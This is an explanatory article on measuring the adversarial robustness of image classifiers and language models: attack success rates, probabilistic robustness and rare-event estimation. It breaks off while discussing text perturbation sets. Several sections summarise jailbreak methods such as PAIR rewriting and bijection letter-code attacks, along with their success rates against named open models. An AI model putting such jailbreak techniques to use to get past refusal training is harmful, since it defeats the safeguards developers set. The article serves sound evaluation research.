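# Measuring the robustness of language models over a distribution of attacks

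## What an attack success rate measures

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving as intended when its input changes. Researchers usually test it by attacking the model, which means altering an input or writing a new one so that the model does something its developer did not want. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases on which this works. Researchers developed the practice on programs that label images and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Kumar and Mishra (2025) surveyed the work on language models in *Robustness in Large Language Models* and found no standard definition of robustness and no unified metrics. A reader who sees that an attack "succeeds 12% of the time" therefore needs to know what the researchers counted as a success and which test cases they used.

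### Image classifiers and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values, scores each label on a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels, usually small, that makes the prediction wrong although a person would still see the same object. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* gives the example of a coffee pot that a person can still name after each colour value has changed by at most 32. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), such perturbations have made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs outside the laboratory.

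A test needs a rule about which changes count, and for images the rule is a number. The tester might allow each pixel value to move by at most 8/255 of its range. All the changes within that limit form the perturbation set, Δ. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, give the standard definition: a perturbation δ taken from Δ succeeds against a classifier *f* on an image *x* with correct label *y* if

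$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y.$$

The tester has to choose Δ so that *y* remains the true label of every altered image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in Δ.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly, and for 12 of them some permitted perturbation would change the label. Its robust accuracy is 88%. Computing this figure exactly is usually intractable, even for very small networks, so testers run an attack instead. If the attack finds a working perturbation for 9 of the 12 vulnerable images, the attack success rate (ASR) is 9% and the estimated robust accuracy is 91%. As Djilani and colleagues point out, attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. In their tests, the success rate of an attack called LGV fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target had a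 defence from 2020. The lower figure describes only LGV against that defence, and a stronger attack could succeed much more often on the same model.

Robust accuracy uses the worst perturbation for each image but still averages over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a figure such as 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

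### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats on the longer text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, accordingly treat the model as a map from a text *x* to a probability distribution over whole responses:

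$$f(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token.

Training on large amounts of internet text gives a model some abilities that its developer does not want people to use. The developer therefore trains it further, on example answers and on human preferences between answers, partly to make it refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The base request is that request before the attacker disguises it.

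Chance also affects whether a model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Some of this variation is noise in the labelling or the hardware, since 5 to 12% of requests changed label even at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the verdict from the full set of answers 92.5% of the time. Testers of image classifiers seldom had to consider such variation, because a classifier normally gives the same label to the same pixels.

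### One attempt per request

The simplest ASR for a language model works as follows. Take 100 base requests, apply an attack to each, sample one answer to each attacked version, and have a judge decide whether the answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. If it counts 12 successes, the one-attempt ASR is 12%. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i),$$

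where $P_i$ is a base request, $R_i$ is the answer to its attacked version, and *J* is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

That 12% describes 100 particular answers, but people quote it to learn how often attacks would succeed more generally. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate the observed rate from its estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate. They call this quantity the attack success probability and argue that it has no definite value until the tester writes down a threat model. Their threat model has three parts: criteria for what counts as success, a distribution over the requests of interest, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The judge only approximates the criteria, and the 100 requests only approximate the distribution. They also find the name "attack success rate" misleading, because an ASR gives the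 share of the attacker's *goals* that are met, not the share of attacks that succeed. The two shares are equal when the attacker makes one attempt per request, but can differ when several are allowed.

The outcome of a single attempt can depend on chance through both the sampled answer and the choice of attack. The elicitation probability $q(P,a)$ is the chance that one sampled answer to request *P* under attack *a* shows the unwanted behaviour. If the attacker picks *a* at random, the average of $q(P,a)$ over that choice is the per-request success probability, $p(P)$. The one-attempt ASR estimates the average of $p(P)$ over requests, to the extent that the judge is reliable. Models that behave very differently can have the same average. One model might always show the unwanted behaviour on 12 of the 100 requests and never on the other 88, while another might show it 12% of the time on every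 request.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a real shift of this sort. They sampled answers from two Llama 2 chat models to 100 unaltered harmful requests, 49 times under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% in almost every setting. But raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, while it raised the chances of others from practically zero to slightly above it, which matters a good deal to an attacker who can keep trying.

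### Three questions about one model

The worst-case question is whether any successful attack exists, and robust accuracy for images is based on it. A language model that samples its answers gives almost every string some tiny probability, so for these models the question has to be whether there is an attack for which $q(P,a)$ exceeds some threshold, such as one half.

To find how often a typical attack succeeds, the tester first has to decide what "typical" means and then average $q(P,a)$.

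An average attack success rate does not show how success is spread over the attacks. The same average can result from one attack that accounts for every success or from many weak attacks that each break different requests.

The answers can differ widely. In an invented example, ten attacks are each tried once on the same 100 requests, and 120 of the 1,000 attempts succeed.

| How the 120 successes fall | Average attack | Best attack | Requests that at least one attack breaks |
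|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack breaks the same 12 requests | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Each attack breaks 12 requests, overlapping as little as possible | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| One attack breaks all 100, a second breaks 20, the rest none | 12% | 100% | 100% |

For image classifiers, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends using the result of the most successful attack on each example. Otherwise researchers end up with statements such as "A resists attack X better and B resists attack Y better", which do not settle which defence is stronger.

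Results for language models show the same kind of divergence. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tests two jailbreak methods on 100 requests under many settings. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the request over several rounds. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target model a letter code and sends the request in that code.

| Method and target | Settings | Average setting | Best setting | Requests that at least one setting breaks |
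|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A paper that reported only the best setting on Mistral-7B would give a success rate of 81%, five times the average of 15.9%. The average also depends on which settings are included. It weights all 36 equally, although 15 of them never succeeded on that model. Dropping the 18 settings that scramble the most letters would raise it to about 28% without any change in the model. The best setting uses a code that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it is hardly an encoding attack. The 100% in the last column may be partly luck, because 36 settings give 36 tries at each request.

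Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, recommends measuring the worst case in malicious settings and the probability of failure in benign ones, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) also prefers worst-case measures for security, since an attacker who finds a weakness will probably keep using it. A jailbreak has an attacker by definition, so this reasoning suggests that an average over attacks is the wrong measure.

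One working jailbreak proves that a model can be broken, but an attack success rate distinguishes a model that fails on one attack in three from one that fails on one in a million. Real attackers also have limited time and knowledge, and they do not always find the best attack that exists. A probability can reflect those limits if the distribution behind it resembles what attackers do, which is a large assumption.

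### Two meanings of "a distribution of attacks"

The literature uses the phrase for two different things.

In one usage, the attacks are random changes to a single input. The tester fixes an image, draws perturbations from a stated distribution, and measures how often the label changes. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Most of the work concerns images, and 12 of the 15 evaluation methods that Zhao tabulates deal only with image classification.

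In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) applied the idea to language models by using them as classifiers. Their program makes up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing randomly chosen words with words of similar meaning. The model then labels the sentiment of each variant as positive or negative. This is nearly as convenient as testing an image classifier, because the tester can still check whether the label changed. The method does not cover jailbreaks, where the output is free text.

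In the other usage, the distribution is over attack methods and their settings, as in the experiments of Maple and colleagues. This usage also has a history in image research. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) scored 16 defences against many types of attack, in the average case and in the worst, and found that attacks that shift pixels around the picture were generally the hardest to resist. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* uses measures that take the strongest perturbation of each attack type, then either average the errors over the types or take the largest. The average is therefore an average of worst cases, not the probability that a random perturbation causes an error.

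A tester can draw an attack method, then settings for that method, then a random variant of the request, and finally sample an answer from the model. The resulting success rate averages over all four draws, so readers can interpret it only if the tester states how each one was made.

### What the image measure needs

To estimate an image classifier's probability of failure, a tester needs a perturbation set, a distribution over it that a computer can sample, and a clear test of error. All three are easy to specify for pixels. The set contains every image within 8/255 of the original, one line of code can sample it uniformly, and an error is a changed label.

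Text has no obvious counterpart to the pixel limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that researchers almost always leave the attacker's input unbounded, since any input might draw out a harmful answer. But some inputs should not count. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker just typed reveals no new weakness. Measuring the distance between two texts does not help much, because changing a few letters can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

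Attacks are hard to sample representatively. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and a prompt drawn uniformly at random would be gibberish. Attacks that work often rely on role-play, persuasion or a conversation over several turns, and no standard distribution generates those in the proportions that attackers use. In practice, testers sample from the methods available to them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) shows formally that, for models that return a discrete verdict, the ASR is a consistent estimate of vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks. More data from that family improves the estimate but doesn't measure vulnerability to other attacks.

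The test of error is the least settled of the three. A model may refuse but still give part of the forbidden answer, or it may agree and then write nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues note that even human raters may disagree about what is harmful. The choice of judge can also change the result greatly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeatedly asking unaltered requests had a 100% success rate when the check only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the same attack by a stricter standard.

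## How robustness is measured over a distribution of perturbations in image classifiers

Webb and colleagues proposed measuring the probability that a random input makes a neural network fail. This measure suits cases where some failures are unavoidable. One of their examples is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody can expect such a network to make no mistakes, and it would probably have to be too large for anyone to prove that it makes none. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, and it can compare the probability of failure with the risk it is prepared to accept. Knowing only that some failure exists would not help it decide, because that is true of nearly every network.

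### The probability of failure as an integral

The tester needs a trained network, a score function *s* and an input distribution *p*. The score function turns an input into a number that grows as the network gets closer to failing. For a classifier, let $z_i(x)$ be the network's score for label *i* on image *x*, and let *c* be the label that it gives to the unaltered image. Then

$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c}\,\bigl(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\bigr)$$

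is the margin by which the best rival label beats *c*. If "cat" scores 5.1 and the runner-up "dog" scores 3.8, then *s* is −1.3. A perturbation that moves the two scores to 5.0 and 4.9 raises *s* to −0.1, so the label is still "cat", but only just. A value of zero or more counts as a failure.

The distribution *p* describes which perturbed images the tester wants to consider and how likely each one is. The usual choice is uniform over every image within some distance ε of the original. The measure is then the probability that an image drawn from *p* fails:

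$$\mathcal{I}[p,s] = P_{X\sim p}\bigl(s(X)\ge 0\bigr) = \int \mathbb{1}\{s(x)\ge 0\}\,p(x)\,dx .$$

Many later papers report the complement, $1-\mathcal{I}$, and call it probabilistic robustness. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir define it this way in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026). *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes the same quantity as the share of perturbations that leave the label unchanged in an endless series of independent draws. The integral is for a single image, and the value for a whole classifier is the average over test images.

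The obvious way to estimate $\mathcal{I}$ is to draw many inputs from *p* and count the failures, which works well when failures are common. But if the true probability of failure is 3 in 10 million, a tester who draws a million perturbations will see no failures about 74% of the time. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 330 million draws for one image.

### Adaptive multi-level splitting

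Webb and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique for rare events that goes back to work on particle transmission in 1951. The idea is to write one rare event as a chain of fairly common ones. Choose levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ for the score. An input that fails must have passed every level on the way, so

$$P\bigl(s(X)\ge 0\bigr)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\bigl(s(X)\ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X)\ge L_{k-1}\bigr).$$

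Each factor can be as large as one in ten, and a modest sample is enough to estimate it. The adaptive version sets the levels as it goes along. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, and a uniform *p*, it runs as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbed images from *p* and compute *s* for each.
2. Sort the scores and set the level at the score that the top tenth of the images reach. If that score is above zero, set the level at zero.
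3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of images at or above the level.
4. Discard the images below the level, and bring the set back up to 10,000 by copying survivors at random.
5. Move each copy by a random walk of 1,000 steps. At each step, propose a small random change, and accept it only if the new image is still in the perturbation set and still scores at or above the level.
6. Stop if the level is zero. Otherwise go back to step 2.

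The random walk is there because copying alone would leave many identical images. It spreads the copies out over the region above the current level, so that some of them land higher still. (If *p* is not uniform, the rule for accepting a step also takes into account how likely *p* makes the new image.)

Suppose the level rises six times, and each time one tenth of the images survive. In the seventh round, 3,000 of the 10,000 images have a score of zero or more, so the level is set to zero and the run ends. The estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.3 = 3\times10^{-7}$, or 3 in 10 million.

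This run evaluates the network about 70 million times, nearly all of them in the random walks. If the walks produced perfectly independent images, the standard error would be about 7.5% of the estimate, and simple sampling would need about 590 million draws to match it. The advantage of splitting grows quickly as failures become rarer. If the probability were a million times smaller, splitting would need six more levels and about 130 million evaluations in total, while simple sampling would need about 300 trillion draws for equal accuracy.

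Real walks fall short of that ideal because copies of one survivor start in the same place and may not separate fully. Webb and colleagues found that longer walks always helped, and that keeping much more than a tenth of the images per round biased the estimate. No setting entirely removes the risk of missing a small failing region surrounded by images with low scores, because the procedure moves toward failure through images with increasingly high scores.

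The original algorithm could not stop when failure was impossible, because the level would keep approaching zero forever. Webb and colleagues added a floor, $P_{\min}$. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below the floor, the tester can stop and report zero. In one experiment they set the floor at $e^{-250}$, roughly $10^{-109}$. A reported zero is therefore a statistical conclusion, while a positive estimate is stronger evidence because the run ends with failing images, which prove that failures exist.

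### How well the estimates held up

Webb and colleagues ran their main test on a network small enough for formal verification to establish the correct answers. The network takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. Verification had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties to be checked can be violated and that the other 328 always hold. Splitting gave the right verdict on all 500. Simple sampling, with 10 billion draws per property, wrongly reported that the 8 properties with the rarest violations were safe. It took about three minutes per property, while a typical splitting run took about three seconds.

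They then ran splitting on ten test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with perturbations of various sizes. Where failures were common enough for simple sampling to work with 5 billion draws, the two methods agreed closely. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values as MNIST digits and needed longer random walks for similar accuracy. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they used a network of about 2 million parameters and only 300 images per round because memory was limited. The estimates again matched simple sampling, and took 5 to 15 minutes compared with an hour for simple sampling.

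The tests on the collision network confirm that splitting can distinguish zero from non-zero probabilities, and the image tests confirm its estimates of the larger probabilities. The method is most useful for very small probabilities, but no independent figure was available to check its estimates of these on images.

Webb and colleagues also used the measure to track a digit classifier while they trained it to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The classifier mostly resisted random perturbations of that size from the start. Training made failures rarer at size 0.2. At size 0.3, failures first became rarer, then more common again after about 20 passes through the data. The formal method they compared against ran out of memory at both larger sizes, so it could not have detected this reversal.

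### Attacks that occupy almost no probability

Webb and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measure. Where there is "an explicit and effective adversary", the tester may care more about the distance to the nearest failure than about how common failures are. An attacker could find failing inputs even if their total probability is below $P_{\min}$ or exactly zero. They reply that many practical cases are different, because sometimes it is unrealistic to expect a network without nearby failures, the network is too large to verify, or the bad inputs arise by chance rather than from an attacker's search. This reply doesn't address settings with a capable attacker.

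A geometric example shows how severe the problem can be. Suppose the boundary between the right label and a wrong one is a flat surface at distance *d* from an image with *D* pixel values. An attacker who moves the image directly toward the boundary needs a change of length *d*. A random change of length *r* typically moves the image only about $r/\sqrt{D}$ toward or away from the boundary, because most of the change is parallel to it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{D}$ is about 388, and a random change ten times as long as *d* would cross the boundary with a probability below $10^{-300}$. Splitting with a floor of $10^{-109}$ would report this probability as zero, although an attacker could cause a misclassification with a tenth of the permitted change.

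Real decision boundaries are curved, so the gap between random and worst-case perturbations has to be measured in experiments. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) tested the standard classifier ResNet-50 with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted an image as broken if any of them changed its predicted label. The random perturbations still broke far fewer images than deliberate attacks of the same size, except when the perturbations were large.

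Rossolini then looked at what lies between noise and attack. Take the direction *v* in which an attack moved the image, and draw random perturbations that lean toward it:

$$R(x;v,\kappa,r)=P_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\kappa v,\,I)}\bigl[\hat y(x+\Pi_r(\xi))\neq y\bigr].$$

Here ξ is Gaussian noise centred on κ*v*, and $\Pi_r$ rescales it to the size *r* of the original attack. At κ = 0 the noise is centred on zero, so *R* is the error rate under plain noise. As κ grows, the perturbations approach the original attack. If *R* is already high at small κ, the attack lies in a broad region where the classifier fails, which noise might plausibly hit. Rossolini uses $\kappa = D^{1/4}$, about 19 for these images, as a reference point at which the perturbations still resemble noise.

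The comparison of attacks on ResNet-50 used 2,000 ImageNet images and allowed each pixel value to move by up to 8/255. PGD (projected gradient descent) changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the classifier's error fastest. FGSM takes a single such step. A third attack, designed by Rossolini, looks for broad regions where the classifier fails.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Error rate at the reference κ | κ needed for a 25% error rate |
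|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Rossolini's attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD causes the classifier to mislabel every image, but the perturbations it finds lie in regions so narrow that perturbations biased moderately toward them almost always miss. FGSM, which most researchers regard as a weak attack, is a better guide to where noise might cause misclassification. The success rate of a strong attack is therefore a poor predictor of the probability of random failure, and vice versa.

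### Scales between the average and the worst case

Two groups of researchers have tried to define something in between. Both work with the loss $\ell$, the penalty used in training, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, take the *q*-norm of the loss over random perturbations δ:

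$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\bigl[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^{q}\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/q}.$$

With *q* = 1, this is the average loss. A larger *q* gives more weight to the worst perturbations, and as *q* goes to infinity the formula approaches the largest loss, ignoring any set of perturbations with probability zero. If 999 in 1,000 perturbations of an image have a loss of 0.1 and the other has a loss of 5, the *q*-norm is 0.105 at *q* = 1, 0.19 at *q* = 2, 2.5 at *q* = 10 and 4.7 at *q* = 100. Simple sampling estimates the *q*-norm poorly when *q* is large, because the result depends on perturbations that are rarely sampled. Rice and colleagues got much better estimates by using random walks here as well, moving gradually from the original distribution to one that concentrates on high losses.

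The scale adds little if the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for an error. Raising the loss to a power then doesn't change it, so the *q*-norm for an image with failure probability $\mathcal{I}$ is $\mathcal{I}^{1/q}$. At *q* = 6, a probability of one in a million becomes 0.1, but the ranking of images stays the same.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that no clear relationship connects a value of *q* with how robust the classifier is. They set a tolerance ρ instead, and require that all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations be harmless. For right-or-wrong losses, the quantity to minimise is the share of images that break this rule:

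$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\mathbb{1}\bigl\{P_{\delta}\bigl(h(x+\delta)\neq y\bigr)>\rho\bigr\}\Bigr].$$

For graded losses, Robey and colleagues use the smallest number *u* that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. In the example above, *u* is 0.1 for a tolerance of 1% and 5 for a tolerance of 0.01%. The tolerance is easy to understand, but *u* doesn't reflect how bad the ignored perturbations are. For training, they replace *u* with the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a tolerance of 1%, the CVaR in the example is 0.59, because the average includes the rare loss of 5.

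They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with this method and compared them with others. The perturbations could move each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Images on which at least 99% of random perturbations are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| On images altered by PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

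Their classifier is the best of the three by the tolerance measure and the worst under attack. Allowing a classifier to fail on a tiny fraction of perturbations changes the problem a great deal. Robey and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes, the accuracy a classifier must lose to be robust to all but a fixed fraction ρ of perturbations shrinks like $1/\sqrt{D}$ as the number of dimensions $D$ grows. With ρ = 0, this loss of accuracy does not shrink to zero. The reason is the same geometry that makes attacks hard to find by random sampling.

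*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) also criticises the tolerance measure. The tester has to justify the choice of ρ, and no finite sample can verify that the failure probability is below it. In practice the tester also sets a permitted chance that the verdict is wrong, and so reports a probability about a probability. This is awkward to explain, but it applies to any probability estimated from samples, including the integral of Webb and colleagues. The difficulty of choosing ρ is more specific to the tolerance measure. A tolerance of 1% may suit sensor noise, but it makes little sense against someone who can try a thousand perturbations.

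### Several kinds of attack

All of these measures use one distribution of perturbations. A classifier may face several kinds at once, and there are at least two ways to combine them.

One is to average. The ImageNet-UA benchmark, from OpenAI's work on unforeseen adversaries, scores a classifier against six attacks that its developers should not have trained on. They include artificial fog and snow, elastic warping, and changes to the compressed form of the image. In each, an optimiser picks the details, such as the angle and brightness of the snowflakes, to do the most damage. Randomly generated fog or snow had little effect on the classifiers. The score for attack *A* on model *M* is

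$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Each attack's score is the sum of the model's accuracies at six sizes of the attack, divided by the sum of the best accuracies the researchers could reach at those sizes by training specifically against that attack. The division prevents a very strong attack from lowering every model's score and a weak one from raising it. The overall score is the unweighted mean over the six attacks.

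An ordinarily trained classifier scored 14.0 overall. Training against changes of limited size to each pixel, the most common defence, raised this to 42.3 at a moderate strength. Stronger training of the same type raised the score against pixel changes from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the overall score to 31.8, a decline that testing only against pixel changes would have missed. The overall score is the mean of six tests, weighted equally by convention. The weights do not estimate how often fog or elastic warping would occur in practice, so the mean is not a probability of failure.

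The alternative is to let an adversary choose. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give each image *x* a family $\mathcal{U}(x)$ of permitted distributions. The adversary picks one, chance picks a perturbation *z* from it, and the loss of a classifier *h* is

$$\mathrm{DAL}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\;P_{z\sim u}\bigl(h(z)\neq y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

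Suppose that on some image, blur causes an error 2% of the time, added noise 4% and random rotation 30%. The image then contributes 30%, the highest of the three rates, rather than their average of 12%. The formula reduces to the average-case probability if the family has only one distribution, and to the ordinary worst case if every distribution in the family puts all its weight on a single perturbation.

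Ahmadi and colleagues were motivated by randomized smoothing, a defence in which the classifier adds noise to an image several times and takes a majority vote of its predictions. An attacker can choose the altered image but not the noise, and so in effect chooses a distribution. They proved that a learner can estimate this loss from samples. With *k* distributions per image, the number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of *k*, but the total work grows in proportion to *k* because the learner has to draw perturbations from each distribution. The family of distributions can be infinite if every member is close enough to one of *k* representatives. However, someone still has to specify the family, and the result gives no protection against a distribution far from all its members.

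### Whether adversarial training already lowers the probability

Adversarial training means training a classifier on images that an attack has altered, to improve its worst-case performance. If this also makes random failures rare, developers may not need separate methods to prevent them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, compared 222 trained models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training usually does both. The results below are for one type of network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a strong set of standard attacks, and perturbation sizes are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the previous column multiplied by the accuracy on unaltered images.

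| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average probability of a correct label, size 0.03 | The same, size 0.12 | Correctly labelled images on which at least 99% of perturbations are harmless, size 0.03 | As a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
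| With CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training gives the best result in every probability column that Zhang and colleagues report, with a wide margin at perturbation size 0.12, which is larger than any size used in training. Training on noise does not make classifiers robust to adversarial attacks, since their accuracy falls to zero under AutoAttack.

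Whether the robustness comes "for free" depends on which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues compute these probabilities only over images that the classifier labels correctly when unperturbed. They argue that a prediction that is already wrong cannot be meaningfully robust, and they consider it inconsistent that Robey and colleagues include such images. But adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points, and this calculation excludes the images that the resulting classifier gets wrong. When all images are counted, adversarial training ranks last at size 0.03 and plain noise training ranks first. At size 0.12, adversarial training ranks first under either count. Its advantage also carried over less well to new images. Between training images and new ones, its average probability of a correct label at size 0.03 fell by 11.4 points, compared with 4.8 for training with uniform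 noise.

In the same experiments, measured robustness also depended on the noise distribution. At size 0.12, the ordinary classifier kept the correct label 47.07% of the time under uniform noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise. The adversarially trained classifier kept it 94.85% of the time under uniform noise and 91.29% under Laplace noise.

Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at the probability alone. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) partly challenges this. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also train on attacked images, but give less weight to those with the most extreme losses, so that training focuses less on rare worst cases. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network and perturbations of size 0.2, this raised the average probability of a correct label from 58.99% under standard PGD training to 67.12%, but lowered accuracy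 under a PGD attack from 24.04% to 17.26%. The best of the older methods already reached a probability of 66.51% at that size, and at size 0.1 the probability rose only from 92.06% to 92.28%. Dedicated training can therefore beat adversarial training on the probability, mostly for large perturbations, but with lower worst-case accuracy.

### Four properties the method relies on

Splitting needs no human supervision because small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged. One round can involve ten million altered images that nobody inspects, so every changed label has to count as an error. This is valid only while the perturbations stay small. Some of the MNIST runs included perturbations large enough to let every pixel take any value, and at that size a changed label may be correct.

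The method also depends on being able to draw independent samples from *p*, which is easy for pixels, and to make small moves that preserve *p*. Neighbouring images usually have similar scores, so a walk made of such moves can make progress.

Splitting also requires a graded score. Suppose *s* were −1 for every correct label and 0 for every error. If fewer than a tenth of the first 10,000 images were misclassified, the cutoff for the top tenth of scores would be −1, and every image would survive. The next round would be no closer to failure, and the running estimate would stay at 1, so it would never reach the floor $P_{\min}$ that stops the run. Simple sampling still works with a yes-or-no score, but only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. Applying splitting to a language model therefore requires a substitute for the classifier's margin.

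Finally, the output has to be repeatable. Webb and colleagues define *s* as a deterministic function of the input, so an image that has passed a level stays above it. If the score varied between runs, some images would pass a level by luck, and the procedure would copy them even though they were no closer to failure. Treating the random seed as part of the input and including it in *p* would restore repeatability. However, even a small change to the seed can produce an unrelated output, so a random walk over seeds would amount to drawing again from scratch.

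## Defining which texts count as attacks

Attacks on images are usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. A computer can check this limit instantly, and testers can trust that an image within it keeps its true label. For text, rules that a computer can check easily tend to allow changes in meaning, and checking the meaning reliably usually takes a person.

### Why text has no small changes

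A pixel value can move by one step out of 255 without anyone noticing, but a reader can see even the smallest change to a text, which adds, removes or replaces one character. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that an indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text".

Tokens also have no useful order. A model's vocabulary numbers them, but token 5,001 need not resemble token 5,000, so a rule such as "move each token by at most eight places" would be meaningless. Models convert tokens into vectors, and related words often have vectors that are close together, but almost every point between those vectors corresponds to no token, so an attacker who can only type text cannot use it.

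A count of changed words is no better guide to meaning than a count of changed letters. For example, Morris and colleagues change the meaning of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" by replacing one word, "summer's", with "winter's".

They propose to describe the permitted changes by a list of constraints instead. Each constraint $C_i$ is a yes-or-no test on the original text *x* and the altered text *x′*, and the perturbation set contains the texts that pass all of them:

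$$\Delta(x)=\{x' : C_1(x,x')=\dots=C_n(x,x')=1\}.$$

The constraints can concern meaning, grammar, character overlap, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which apply depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while a spammer may not. Preserving a text's meaning does not always preserve its correct label. For example, if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" changes the correct answer.

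### Synonym substitution

The closest relative of the pixel limit is a rule that lets the attacker replace each word with a similar one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give every word $x_i$ a list $S(x,i)$ of permitted words, which includes $x_i$ itself. The perturbation set is every text that takes one word from each list:

$$\Delta(x)=\{\tilde x : \tilde x_i\in S(x,i)\ \text{for every } i\},\qquad |\Delta(x)|=\prod_i |S(x,i)|.$$

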